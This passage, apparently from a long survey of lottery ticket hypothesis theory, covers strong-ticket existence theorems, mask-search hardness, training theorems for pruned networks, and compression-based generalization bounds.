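A strong ticket can be a small part of the random network without being smaller than the target network. In Malach and colleagues' construction, the number of kept weights is a constant multiple of the number in the target. Pruning removes almost all of the random network's weights only because that network is so large to begin with.

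Using subset sums allows a much smaller random network, but the mask keeps a larger share of it. By the same counting argument, approximating every value between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes at least 100 different subset sums, since each sum covers an interval of length 0.02. The minimum size of the collection of random numbers therefore depends on how many of them the mask may keep for each target weight, as follows:

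| Numbers kept per target weight | Smallest possible collection | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 15 | 13% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% |
| 4 | 9 | 44% |

These are lower limits, because random sums overlap and leave gaps. A strong ticket can be very sparse only if the random network is much larger than the target. In an MNIST experiment, Pensia and colleagues imitated a trained network with 397,000 weights and an accuracy of 97.19%. The copy matched that accuracy but used 3.7 million random numbers, more than nine for each original weight.

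Searches that start without a target have reached higher sparsity, but with some loss of accuracy. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* attaches an adjustable gate to each random weight, adds noise so that gradient descent can open and close the gates, and penalizes the expected number of open ones. In a random Wide ResNet-50, the method reached 88% on CIFAR-10 with 9.5% of the weights. The paper reports the same accuracy for edge-popup with 50% of the weights. That accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, where a trained ResNet-20, a far smaller network, reaches about 92%. A random ViT-base, a Transformer image classifier, reached 76% with a tenth of its weights, compared with 85% for a trained and lightly pruned version.

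### Convolutions and attention

The early theorems covered only fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Burkholz, and separately da Cunha, Natale and Viennot, extended them to convolutional networks in 2022. Extending them to language models was harder because of attention, the part of a Transformer that sets how much each token's representation depends on the other tokens.

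Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) already had experimental evidence in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* They built all the layers of a translation model from one random weight matrix, with a different mask for each layer. On a German–English benchmark, the model scored 29.45 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Replacing its random word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) with pretrained ones raised the score to 34.14, or 98% of a trained model's score. That gain therefore came from the only weights in the model that were not random.

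The theorem for attention came in November 2025, when Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) published *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. Attention multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, then compares tokens i and j through the score

x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j

The attention score depends only on the product of the query and key matrices, so pruning has to approximate that product, not each matrix separately. Pruning can't make a single random matrix approximate an arbitrary one, because each entry either keeps its random value or becomes zero. But each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and pruning can keep a subset whose sum is close to the target value, as in the subset-sum problem. The same argument applies to the product of the value and output matrices. The random attention layer therefore needs no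 extra depth, only a hidden dimension of about d log(Hd^{3/2}/ε), where d is the input dimension, H is the number of attention heads and ε is the allowed error. The error also doesn't grow with the length of the text.

In a small synthetic test, the error halved with roughly every 12 additional hidden dimensions, in line with the theorem. The proof also uses larger random query and key weights than usual. When Otsuka and colleagues used such weights in GPT-2 models and searched for masks with edge-popup, the subnetworks predicted text better, a rare case of this theory leading to a practical improvement.

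Their theorem for complete Transformers is less satisfactory because it leaves out the normalization layers that practical models use, and the width in its bound grows with the square of the number of blocks. Omitting normalization matters because *Find A Winning Sign* traced a failure to transfer trained signs to those layers.

### Quantized weights

Computers store weights with limited precision, so the allowed values form a grid, which makes it possible for a pruned random network to copy a target exactly. Kumar and Natale (2025) proved this in *Quantization vs Pruning* for a random network of width about d log(1/s), where s is the grid spacing. Such a network can be reduced to that precision and pruned to compute exactly the same function as any target on a suitable grid. They also proved a matching lower limit on the width for two-layer networks. Earlier theorems covered random weights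 with only two possible values, but their tickets only approximated the target.

Kumar and Natale bound the probability of failure by a constant times N / b^{1/7}, where b is the number of bits per weight and N is the number of weights in the target. Ignoring the constant, a target with only 1,000 weights would need more than 10²¹ bits per weight to bring this bound below 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for any realistic network.

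In *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) repaired this with a bound that falls exponentially as the random network gets wider. They also combined the exact and approximate results. The extra width now depends on

log((1 + s) / (ε + s))

As the grid becomes infinitely fine, s goes to zero and the expression becomes log(1/ε), as in Pensia and colleagues' theorem. If the copy must be exact, ε is zero and the expression becomes log(1 + 1/s), as in the 2025 theorem.

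### Finding the mask

All these proofs use the target's weights to choose the mask. Orseau and colleagues call this an "oracle" procedure because they wanted to know what the best possible pruning could achieve. Once the target is known, finding the mask is fairly easy. Subset-sum problems are hard in general, but here each weight gives a separate, small problem. A set of 21 numbers has about two million subsets, which a computer can check quickly. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale solved enough of these problems for a network the size of ResNet-50, with 25 million 8-bit weights, in about 33 minutes on an ordinary processor. But anyone who has the target's weights already has an accurate network, usually a smaller one, and doesn't need the ticket.

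Without a target, the choices all affect one another and the search is hard in the worst case. Malach and colleagues derived this from their theorem that a sufficiently wide random three-layer network contains a subnetwork imitating each suitable two-layer network. An efficient algorithm that always found the best subnetwork would therefore do about as well as the best two-layer network on any data. Earlier work had shown that doing that is computationally hard.

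Malach and colleagues refer only to "certain hardness assumptions". Pensia and colleagues describe the search for a good mask as NP-hard, and Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale say the same about identifying the target. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Assuming that P ≠ NP is weaker than assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). P versus NP is still open, so the NP-hardness results stand. But NP-hardness alone does not imply that finding the best mask takes exponential time, and the refutation removes the usual argument that it does.

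Worst-case hardness also applies to ordinary training, which still works well on real data. Edge-popup likewise finds good masks for classifying photographs, but the existence theorems do not explain why. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when edge-popup swaps one connection for another, the loss on the current batch falls, provided the change is small. They did not prove that repeated swaps lead to a good subnetwork.

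### What the theorems leave out

The theorems prove one version of the existence claim, because a sufficiently wide random network contains a sparse ticket whenever some small target network can match the wide network's trained accuracy. But the proofs assume that this small, accurate target exists. The same proofs also show that a wide enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates a small target that misclassifies every image.

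The theorems also require networks much wider than those in which Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets. Suppose the target classifies MNIST digits with a single hidden layer of ten neurons, and ε and δ are both 0.01. Pensia and colleagues' formula then requires about 11,000C neurons in the first random layer, where C is a constant. LeNet-300-100 has 300, so unless C is below 0.03, the theorem does not guarantee that it contains even this tiny target. Yet IMP finds a matching ticket of about 9,500 weights in LeNet-300-100.

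The proofs also don't involve IMP or any training after pruning. IMP keeps weights that are large at the end of training, while the proofs keep whichever random weights add up to the right total. The resulting subnetworks differ in accuracy before training. Zhou and colleagues' magnitude masks raised an untrained LeNet's accuracy well above chance, but it remained far below that of a strong ticket. A winning ticket gains most of its accuracy from the training that follows pruning.

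The theorems do not explain why a winning ticket's mask works best with its original weights. A strong ticket does depend on its original weights, because the same mask applied to new random weights would pick out meaningless sums. However, the theorems apply to nearly every random draw, each with its own mask, so they give no reason to call some initial values lucky. Winning tickets also depend on their initial weights in a different way. Zhou and colleagues found that in small networks a winning ticket needs only the original signs, not the original sizes, whereas changing the sizes in a subset-sum ticket would ruin the sums. With entirely new weights, IMP tickets usually still learn the task, but more slowly and somewhat less accurately. The theorems cannot account for this difference in trainability because they do not involve any learning process.

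## What has been proved about training a compressed network?

Some theorems cover the training of a compressed network, and each proves something close to one part of Frankle and Carbin's original claim in a simplified setting. The theorems differ mainly in where the compressed network comes from and whether its initial weights matter.

### IMP on a linear model

Elesedy, Kanade and Teh (2020), in *Lottery Tickets in Linear Models*, applied IMP to a weighted sum of fixed features:

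f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_pφ_p(x)

The features φ can be complicated functions, such as the outputs of a trained network's last hidden layer, but training changes only the weights w. In each round, Elesedy and colleagues trained the model until the squared error stopped falling, then removed one weight.

If the features are uncorrelated and equally large, each trained weight equals the average product of its feature with the target. Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) then removes the feature that explains the target least on its own. Elesedy and colleagues showed that this remains true when the features are only weakly correlated.

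With stronger correlations, IMP can depart from this rule and do better. Suppose the target is φ₁ + φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are uncorrelated, and a third feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The third feature looks the most useful on its own, because its average product with the target is 1.2, compared with 1 for each of the others. But it adds nothing once the other two are included, so training gives it a weight of 0 and the others weights of 1, and IMP removes it. Magnitude after training can be a good guide partly because a trained weight reflects what a feature adds to the others.

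The main theorem concerns a target with only a few relevant features. Suppose that the target is a combination of k of the p features, plus random noise with a spread of σ. Let λ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is small when some features nearly duplicate others. If the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ (8σ² / γ²λ) log(2p/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, IMP can prune down to k features without removing any whose true coefficient is γ or more. With this many examples, training estimates every coefficient to within γ/2. Important features therefore get weights above γ/2 and irrelevant ones get weights below it.

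The proof is cleanest when all the nonzero coefficients are at least γ. If IMP removes a relevant feature with a smaller coefficient, the weights of correlated features change to compensate, and the proof does not account for this. But when all the nonzero coefficients are that large, the first round already separates the relevant features from the rest. One-shot pruning would then work too, so the theorem gives no reason to prune gradually.

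With 1,000 features, σ = 1, γ = ½, λ = ½ and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 680 examples. But the theorem also requires a condition on the features that, as Elesedy and colleagues define it, holds only if the covariance matrix is invertible. The matrix can be invertible only if there are at least as many examples as features, so at least 1,000 here. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to overparameterized models.

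An invertible covariance matrix also means that the squared error has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. Elesedy and colleagues started all the weights at zero, but random values would have led to the same result. Their theorem supports one part of the original claim, that IMP can choose a good mask. It cannot explain why the original weights beat new ones, because both give the same result in this model.

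### Training with a good mask

A network with a hidden layer is harder to analyse, because its loss can have many minima and training can end in a bad one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, took a good mask as given and worked out how much it helps. In their model, an "oracle" network with K hidden neurons generates the data:

y = (1/K) Σ max(w_j*·x, 0) + noise

Each oracle neuron reads only some of the d inputs, which follow a normal distribution. A second network, also with K neurons, must learn the oracle's weights w_j* from N examples. Its mask is accurate if, under some ordering of the neurons, the mask keeps every connection the oracle uses. An accurate mask may keep other connections too, so even the dense network has one.

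Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss is bowl-shaped in a region around the oracle's weights. Their estimate of the region's radius has the form

c₁ − c₂ √(r/N)

where c₁ and c₂ don't depend on r, and r is roughly the average number of connections each neuron keeps. Removing unnecessary connections lowers r and enlarges the region. They conjectured that this is why winning tickets are more stable to SGD noise, since a larger bowl is harder to leave.

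The number of examples needed is proportional to r, while in earlier results for dense networks it was proportional to d. If each neuron keeps 20 of 100 inputs, the number needed falls at least fivefold. With that many examples, training that starts inside the bowl-shaped region approaches the oracle's weights. The error shrinks by a constant factor at each step until only the effect of the noise remains, and the guaranteed rate is faster for smaller r.

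Zhang and colleagues presented these results as a formal justification for the better accuracy and faster learning of winning tickets. But the theorems only compare guarantees. They show that fewer examples are enough for the pruned network, but not that the dense network would fail with the same number. The guarantees are also loose, because the number of examples in the theorem grows with the sixth power of K.

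The experiments give more direct support. In one, Zhang and colleagues used IMP to prune a learner whose oracle had five neurons, each reading 20 of 100 inputs. With more than 100 examples, test error fell until pruning had removed 80% of the connections, which matches the oracle's sparsity, and rose with further pruning. In another, GraSP supplied masks that missed 10–15% of the oracle's connections. The sparser networks still learned faster and needed fewer examples than less sparse ones with equally accurate masks. With LeNet-5 on MNIST and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, some networks pruned by IMP beat dense networks trained on more data.

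This work comes closest to the part of the original claim about speed and accuracy. It leaves out the lucky initial weights, because training starts from an estimate of the oracle's weights rather than from random values. A separate procedure, called tensor initialization, computes that estimate from the training data. Zhang and colleagues also proved that magnitude pruning can find an accurate mask if there are enough examples.

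### Recovering a sparse network directly

If a sparse network generated the data, an algorithm might find it without training a dense network first. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, offered a guarantee of this kind for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They turned the problem into a linear one as follows:

1. A neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v contributes v · max(u·x, 0). On each training example it is either on, when u·x is positive, or off.
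2. Given a fixed list of the examples on which it is on, the neuron's output depends linearly on the product w = uv.
3. List every on–off pattern that a sparse neuron could have on the training data, and give each pattern its own set of weights w. The outputs are then y = Aw, where the matrix A depends only on the data and the patterns.
4. Look for a w with few nonzero entries, using the update

w ← H(w − η Aᵀ(Aw − y))

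The expression inside H is an ordinary gradient step. H keeps the s̃ largest entries of the result and sets the others to zero. This method is called iterative hard thresholding (IHT), and Elesedy and colleagues had pointed out that it is related to IMP. IMP trains fully before each round of pruning and never restores a weight, while IHT prunes after every gradient step and can restore weights it removed earlier.

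The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and no noise. Every pattern has to be on for a minimum share of the examples, and any two patterns have to differ on a minimum share. To ensure this, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci restrict the weights of the sparse network that generated the data, for example by requiring each nonzero hidden weight to be 1 or −1. Under these conditions, IHT converges to that network's weights.

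The conditions are demanding. IHT must keep at least 32 times as many weights as the true network has, although the surplus ones shrink towards zero. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs and two connections per neuron, the formula for the number of patterns gives an upper bound of about 20 billion. The proof's lower bound on curvature is positive only if the number of examples exceeds (2s̃ + s)⁴, where s̃ is the number of weights IHT keeps and s is the number in the true network. Because s̃ is at least 32s, this requires more than (65s)⁴ examples, or about 179 billion for a network with ten weights.

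A more basic difficulty is that different sparse networks can compute the same function. Because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z, two neurons with opposite weights can add up to a linear function. Four neurons can therefore compute

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁

and four others can compute

(x₁ + x₃) + (x₁ − x₃) = 2x₁

Each network has eight nonzero hidden weights, all 1 or −1, as the theorem allows. The networks give the same output for every input, so no algorithm can tell which of them generated the data. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci claim that the sparse weights are uniquely identifiable, but the claim needs a further condition that excludes such cases.

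In practice, IHT worked with far fewer examples than the theorem requires. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci used a random sample of the patterns and updated it during training, which the theorem doesn't cover. On data from random sparse networks with one output, IHT mostly recovered the function better than IMP. With ten hidden neurons and 100 nonzero weights, it reached 99.2% accuracy at distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones in 1.7 seconds, while IMP reached 50.2%, about chance, in 20.6 seconds. IMP must have failed badly here, because IHT reached 98.9% with a single weight applied to one pixel. On all ten digits with 1,000 weights, IHT reached 88.7% and IMP 77.7%, but IHT took three times as long.

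If someone repairs the theorem, it will show that an algorithm can find a good sparse network without dense training, which is one of the practical hopes behind the lottery ticket work. But the theorem assumes that a sparse solution exists, and IHT does not use a dense network's initial weights.

### Neurons as interchangeable parts

The most ambitious theorem about compressed training appeared in October 2025. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*, proved that under certain conditions a much narrower network can follow almost the same training path as a wide one. They start from the fact that the order of the neurons in a layer does not matter. A network with one hidden layer of d neurons computes

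f(x) = Σ v_i σ(w_i·x)

Each neuron can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. The network's output depends only on how these points are distributed.

If the layer is very wide, the points are crowded, and a few of them can replace many. In the simplest example, each neuron is described by one number, and five neurons are at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Three neurons at −2, 0 and 2 can replace them, counted as 1.25, 2.5 and 1.25 neurons. Both sets have a total count of 5, a sum of 0 and a sum of squares of 10, so any quadratic function summed over the neurons gives the same total for both. The sum of fourth powers is 34 for the original neurons but 40 for the replacements.

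These sums, divided by the number of neurons, are the moments of the distribution. A theorem that Tchakaloff published in 1957 implies that a set of points with m coordinates can always be reduced to at most

(m + k)! / (m! k!)

of its own points, with new counts, without changing any moment up to order k. For m = 3 and k = 5, this is 56 points. Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to small clusters of similar neurons. Within a cluster of diameter r, a smooth function is nearly a polynomial, and matching the moments up to order k leaves an error proportional to r^{k+1}. The surviving neurons keep their places, and only their counts change.

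### Following the same training path

The result so far covers compressing a network at one moment. Wang and colleagues extended it to training by using a symmetry of SGD, Adam and similar optimizers, which is that reordering the neurons before training has the same effect as reordering them afterwards. Any prediction of the trained network is therefore a function of the initial neurons that doesn't depend on their order. If that function is smooth enough, compressing the initial neurons barely changes the predictions after training.

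The only adjustment the compressed network needs is to divide each neuron's gradient by its count. A neuron with a count of 10 contributes ten times as much to the output as an ordinary neuron, so its gradient is ten times too large. Dividing by 10 makes the neuron's weights change as they would have in each of the ten original neurons. This correction made no visible difference with Adam, which already rescales each weight's gradient.

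Write θ₀ for the initial weights of the wide network, T for the whole of training and f for any prediction of the trained network. Let θ₀′ and T′ be the compressed weights and their adjusted training. Wang and colleagues' theorem states that for any bounded θ₀ there is a θ₀′ with d′ neurons such that

|f(T′(θ₀′)) − f(T(θ₀))| ≤ ε,  where d′ = O((log(d/ε))^m)

The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the original width. Wang and colleagues also proved that no method can do better in general, because some arrangements of neurons cannot be compressed further without error.

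They tested the theorem on a network with two inputs, one output and 10,000 hidden neurons, using 100,000 noisy examples of an oscillating function. They cut the width to 1,000 while matching moments up to order five, then trained both networks on the same sequence of batches. The two networks' predictions were nearly indistinguishable throughout training, with several optimizers and learning rates. Both networks used the activation function max(z, 0), which doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness conditions because it has a corner at zero.

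In a second test, they compressed networks of width d to 16√d neurons, for example from 10,000 to 1,600. The loss then fell about twice as fast with width on a logarithmic scale. A compressed network can therefore do better than an ordinary random network of the same width, so the result does not just show that the wide network had more neurons than it needed. They also reduced a small attention layer from 4,000 heads to 800 and found good agreement over 250 training steps.

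### How many numbers describe a neuron?

The logarithm makes the compression look dramatic, but the exponent m matters more than the width. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2. Ignoring constants and the allowed error, the formula gives these sizes for a layer of 10,000 neurons:

| Weights per neuron (m) | Neurons needed, (log d)^m |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85 |
| 3 | 780 |
| 4 | 7,200 |
| 5 | 66,000 |
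| 10 | 4.4 billion |

In the oscillating-function task, a neuron has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so m = 3 if it has no bias. For m = 10, the formula gives far more neurons than the layer has, so it guarantees no compression. The constants could change these figures a good deal, but m is much larger in a real network. A neuron in the first hidden layer of LeNet-300-100 has 784 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, or 884 in total. By Tchakaloff's formula, matching even the averages of 884 numbers can take 885 neurons, and the layer has only 300. The method therefore can't guarantee the removal of any neurons from the network in which Frankle and Carbin first found winning tickets.

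Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They hope that high-dimensional data and weights lie close to low-dimensional surfaces, and cite estimates of about 10 dimensions for language. But 10 dimensions is still too many for a layer of 10,000 neurons, unless the constants are very favourable.

### Is this stronger than the original hypothesis?

Wang and colleagues call their result the "dynamical" lottery ticket hypothesis and describe it as a stronger variant of the original, which in some respects it is. The original hypothesis concerns only training time and final accuracy, while their theorem covers the predictions throughout training. Their compression procedure also depends only on the initial weights, not on training data, so the same compressed network works for any task that meets the theorem's conditions.

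However, the theorem doesn't imply the original hypothesis, because it is about a different kind of network. Wang and colleagues remove whole neurons instead of single weights. Multiplying each remaining neuron's outgoing weights by its count turns the result into an ordinary network, but it also changes those weights from their original values. To follow the same path under SGD, the ordinary network would also need a higher learning rate for the outgoing weights of a neuron with a large count and a lower one for its incoming weights.

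The theorem also does not explain why some winning tickets learn faster than the dense network, since a network that copies the dense network's training path takes just as long. The compression does not use the data, so it does not help explain why masks chosen after training work better than masks chosen before it.

The strongest assumption is that the whole training map is analytic, meaning that a Taylor series in the initial weights describes the final predictions. Wang and colleagues expect this when each training step is analytic and the number of steps is limited, but they haven't proved it in general. Even if the map is analytic, it may greatly magnify small differences. In Frankle and colleagues' instability experiments on larger networks, changing the data order near the start was enough to send training to a different region, and a small compression error might do the same.

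The theorem also covers only one set of interchangeable parts at a time, such as a single hidden layer or the heads of an attention layer. Wang and colleagues expect that every layer of a deep network can be compressed to a vanishing fraction of its width, but the rate is an open question. They have proved that some very wide layers contain redundant neurons and can train without them. The original formulation, which uses a mask and the original weights, remains unproved, as they acknowledge.

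### Pruned networks of infinite width

Another way to study training mathematically is to let the width go to infinity, where much of the randomness averages out. For pruned networks, this requires defining a mask for infinitely wide layers. *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2025) does this using the theory of large graphs. It treats a mask between two layers as a graph that links neurons. Suppose the neurons in each layer are sorted by their number of connections and spaced evenly from 0 to 1. As the layers grow, the share of connections present near each pair of positions (u, v) may approach a fixed function W(u, v), called a graphon. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and it can be smooth or blocky.

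Pham and colleagues hypothesized that each pruning method, at a fixed density, has its own graphon for each layer. They tested this with random pruning, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow on networks with widths from 100 to 2,000, repeating each test 100 times. Random pruning gave a constant graphon, since every connection is equally likely to be kept. SNIP and GraSP gave graded patterns, with more connections between well-connected neurons, and SynFlow gave sharp blocks. As the networks widened, their patterns came closer to those at width 2,000. This suggests that the patterns converge, but width 2,000 was itself one of the tested widths, and Pham and colleagues note that they have not proved that the limits exist.

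What they did prove is a theorem about training if the graphons exist. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input x′ changes the output on another input x:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by taking the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights. In the usual infinite-width limit, this kernel stays constant during training and the network learns like a linear model. The error along each eigenvector of the kernel shrinks in proportion to e^{−ηλt}, where λ is the eigenvalue, η is the learning rate and t is the training time. A theorem by Pham and colleagues gives the limiting kernel of a pruned network as a formula in the graphons of its layers. It assumes that the activation function never changes too steeply and that no single connection dominates a neuron's input.

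For random pruning the formula becomes very simple. If each layer keeps a fraction c of its weights and there are L hidden layers, then

Θ_pruned = c^L Θ_dense

With 10% density and three hidden layers, the kernel is 1,000 times smaller, so the network learns 1,000 times more slowly at the same learning rate. Because the slowdown is the same in every direction, a learning rate 1,000 times higher would undo it, and given enough time both networks learn the same function. In this limit, random masks match the dense network at any fixed density, so a winning ticket could not stand out from them.

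The limit also removes any advantage of the original weights. The kernel depends on the graphons but not on the individual random values, so the network trains the same way for almost every draw of initial weights. The derivation also assumes that the weights are independent of the mask. This is true of random pruning, but SNIP and SynFlow choose which weights to keep partly by their size, and IMP chooses by the values they reach in training.

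The theory may be better at explaining differences in early learning speed. Pham and colleagues computed kernels for four-layer networks on MNIST with sparsities from 50% to 95%. As sparsity rose, SNIP and SynFlow concentrated more of the kernel in its five largest eigenvalues. Networks pruned by these two methods also reduced their loss faster in the first 200 training steps than randomly pruned networks did. This is a correlation across three methods, and it provides little evidence about final accuracy. Shuffling a mask within each layer makes its graphon nearly constant, yet in Frankle and colleagues' experiments shuffling did not reduce the accuracy of networks pruned by SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow.

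### The original claim in 2026

Some papers, such as the survey by Liu and colleagues, nevertheless describe the lottery ticket hypothesis as proved. However, most of the proofs the survey lists are of strong lottery ticket theorems. One exception, from 2021, treats training as a dynamical system and projects it onto a low-dimensional surface called an inertial manifold. To explain winning tickets, this surface would have to correspond to a choice of individual weights, because a mask can only keep each weight or set it to zero.

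Recent papers describe the claim more cautiously. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) calls it "still a hypothesis" and notes that its support varies with the architecture. *One Loop, Two Gains* (September 2026) also presents it as a hypothesis. Neither mathematicians nor AI systems seem to have proved or refuted the original claim in 2026.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is hard to prove or refute partly because it is imprecise. It is false as a claim about every network and every task. For example, a network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, that has to learn y = x contains only one smaller subnetwork, which always outputs zero. A proof would have to specify which networks have enough spare capacity. A convincing refutation would need a network that clearly has spare weights but no mask that lets the remaining weights train successfully from their original values.

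## Does compressibility explain why networks generalise?

A network with more weights than training examples usually generalizes, meaning that it does almost as well on new data as on the training data, even though it could memorize the examples and fail on new ones. Pruning suggests a reason, since a network that still works without nine-tenths of its weights may have learned something much simpler than its size implies. Learning theory makes the link between simplicity and generalization precise by showing that a network with a short enough description can't do much worse on new data than it did in training.

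### From bits to test error

Suppose that someone fixes a code before seeing any data, so that each string of b bits describes one network. The basic bound then follows in three steps:

1. Pick one network from the list without looking at the data, and test it on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on those examples by more than t is at most e^{−2nt²}.
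2. Training picks a network after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to cover every network on the list at once. The list has 2^b networks, and the chance that any of them exceeds the limit is at most 2^b e^{−2nt²}.
3. Set this chance equal to δ and solve for t.

With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

test error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Longer descriptions allow more candidate networks, which makes it more likely that one of them fits the training data by luck. Descriptions can vary in length, as long as none is the beginning of another. Random values fixed before the data arrived, including the network's initial weights, don't add to the description's length.

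### A bound for a winning ticket

Take the LeNet-300-100 ticket at 3.6% density, trained on 60,000 MNIST images. Its mask needs about 60,000 bits, and its 9,600 weights need 76,800 bits at 8 bits each, for a total of about 137,000. If the network makes no training errors and δ is 0.05, the bound is

√((137,000 × 0.693 + 3) / 120,000) ≈ 0.89

The ticket's test error is therefore at most 89%. The observed error is about 2%, and random guessing among ten digits gives 90%. Pruning does improve the bound, since the same calculation for the dense network at 8 bits per weight gives 350%, which is no guarantee. But even if storing the surviving weights took no bits, the bits needed for the mask would keep the bound at 59%.

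A sharper formula applies to networks that make no training errors. A network with true error ε gets n examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the same counting argument gives

test error ≤ 1 − e^{−(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n}

This lowers the ticket's error bound to 79%. To guarantee an error of at most 2%, the whole description would have to fit into about 1,740 bits, or less than one bit for every five weights kept.

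Even a much tighter bound of this kind could fail to explain the lottery ticket effect. LeNet with the winning ticket's mask and new random initial weights takes as many bits to describe as the winning ticket itself. Frankle and Carbin found that both versions fit all the training images at densities of 5% and above, but the winning tickets did better on test images. Both versions would therefore get the same bound despite their different test results. The bounds would differ only if the code described the winning ticket's trained weights in fewer bits than the other network's.

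### Shorter descriptions

One way to save bits is to describe the weights less exactly. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added noise to the input of one layer in a trained VGG-19 and found that later layers damped it. The network can therefore work with a rough copy of each layer's weights. They replaced a layer's weight matrix with a shorter list of numbers, each measuring how well the matrix matches a random pattern of 1s and −1s fixed in advance. If there are q such numbers, each with r possible values, and n training examples, the gap between training and test error is at most a constant times √(q log r / n).

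By this count, one layer with 2.4 million weights has about 23,000 effective parameters, or 1% of its weights. An earlier layer with 590,000 weights has 3.5 million effective parameters, nearly six times as many as its weights. Both figures leave out constants, logarithms and the effect of depth. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the error bound is still above 100%, though it is many orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds based on the size of the weights.

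Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used ordinary pruning instead. They removed 98.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, rounded the rest to 16 allowed values and stored the result in 8.1 kilobytes. They then reduced the effective size with a PAC-Bayes bound, which replaces b ln 2 with

KL(Q ‖ P)

P is a probability distribution over networks, fixed before the data arrive, and Q is another distribution, chosen after training. The KL divergence measures how far Q is from P. If many nearby weight settings work equally well, Q can cover all of them, and the description doesn't need to specify a single one. This shortened the description by 1.9 kilobytes and gave an error bound of 46% on MNIST. For a pruned MobileNet on ImageNet, the bound was 96.5%, slightly better than the 99.9% error of guessing among 1,000 classes. It was the first meaningful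 guarantee for a realistic network on that dataset.

The same work shows why a network's tolerance of moderate pruning is weak evidence that it generalizes. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels replaced at random. Every version kept almost all its training accuracy after losing half its weights, even the one that had memorized entirely random labels. Differences appeared only at higher sparsity, where the networks with more random labels lost training accuracy sooner.

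Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got much shorter descriptions without pruning. They restricted training to a random low-dimensional subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Pw

Here P is a random matrix, not the distribution above. P and the initial weights θ₀ are fixed in advance, so only the short list w has to be encoded. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes. The table gives upper bounds on test error.

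| Dataset | Zhou, Veitch and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, starting from a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

For the last column, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the data and counted only the bits needed to describe later changes to it. These bounds are much tighter but explain little about why networks generalise. They showed that almost all the learning happens in the first stage of training, so the bound does little more than measure how well the first network performs on examples that weren't used to train it.

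The bounds in the middle column cover the whole learning process and depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the bound rose to 100% at every subspace size. This is good evidence that compressibility is related to generalisation, but not that sparse subnetworks are, because the networks in these experiments stay dense.

### Bounds for language models

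The bounds of Lotfi and colleagues give stronger guarantees for small networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better. Work on language models has since removed much of this mismatch. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) studied models trained with a roughly constant ratio of parameters to training tokens. Its bound improves with model size because two other quantities shrink: the variation in loss from token to token, and the performance lost by storing the weights with fewer bits.

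*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by describing how a model learned rather than its final weights. A "student" model generates candidate training texts from a random seed that the sender and receiver share. A "teacher" model, trained on real data, picks which text the student trains on next, and the code records only the pick. When the student's predictions already match the teacher's, the pick carries almost no information. The receiver can use the seed and the picks to repeat the training and recover the student exactly.

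For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about one bit per parameter. The gap between training and test loss is at most

C ln V + (σ + √2) √C

C is the description length per training token, multiplied by ln 2. V is the number of different tokens, and σ measures how much the loss varies. With 50,000 different tokens and without the σ term, the gap is at most about 2.0 for a code of four bits per parameter and about 0.6 for one bit per parameter. For comparison, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

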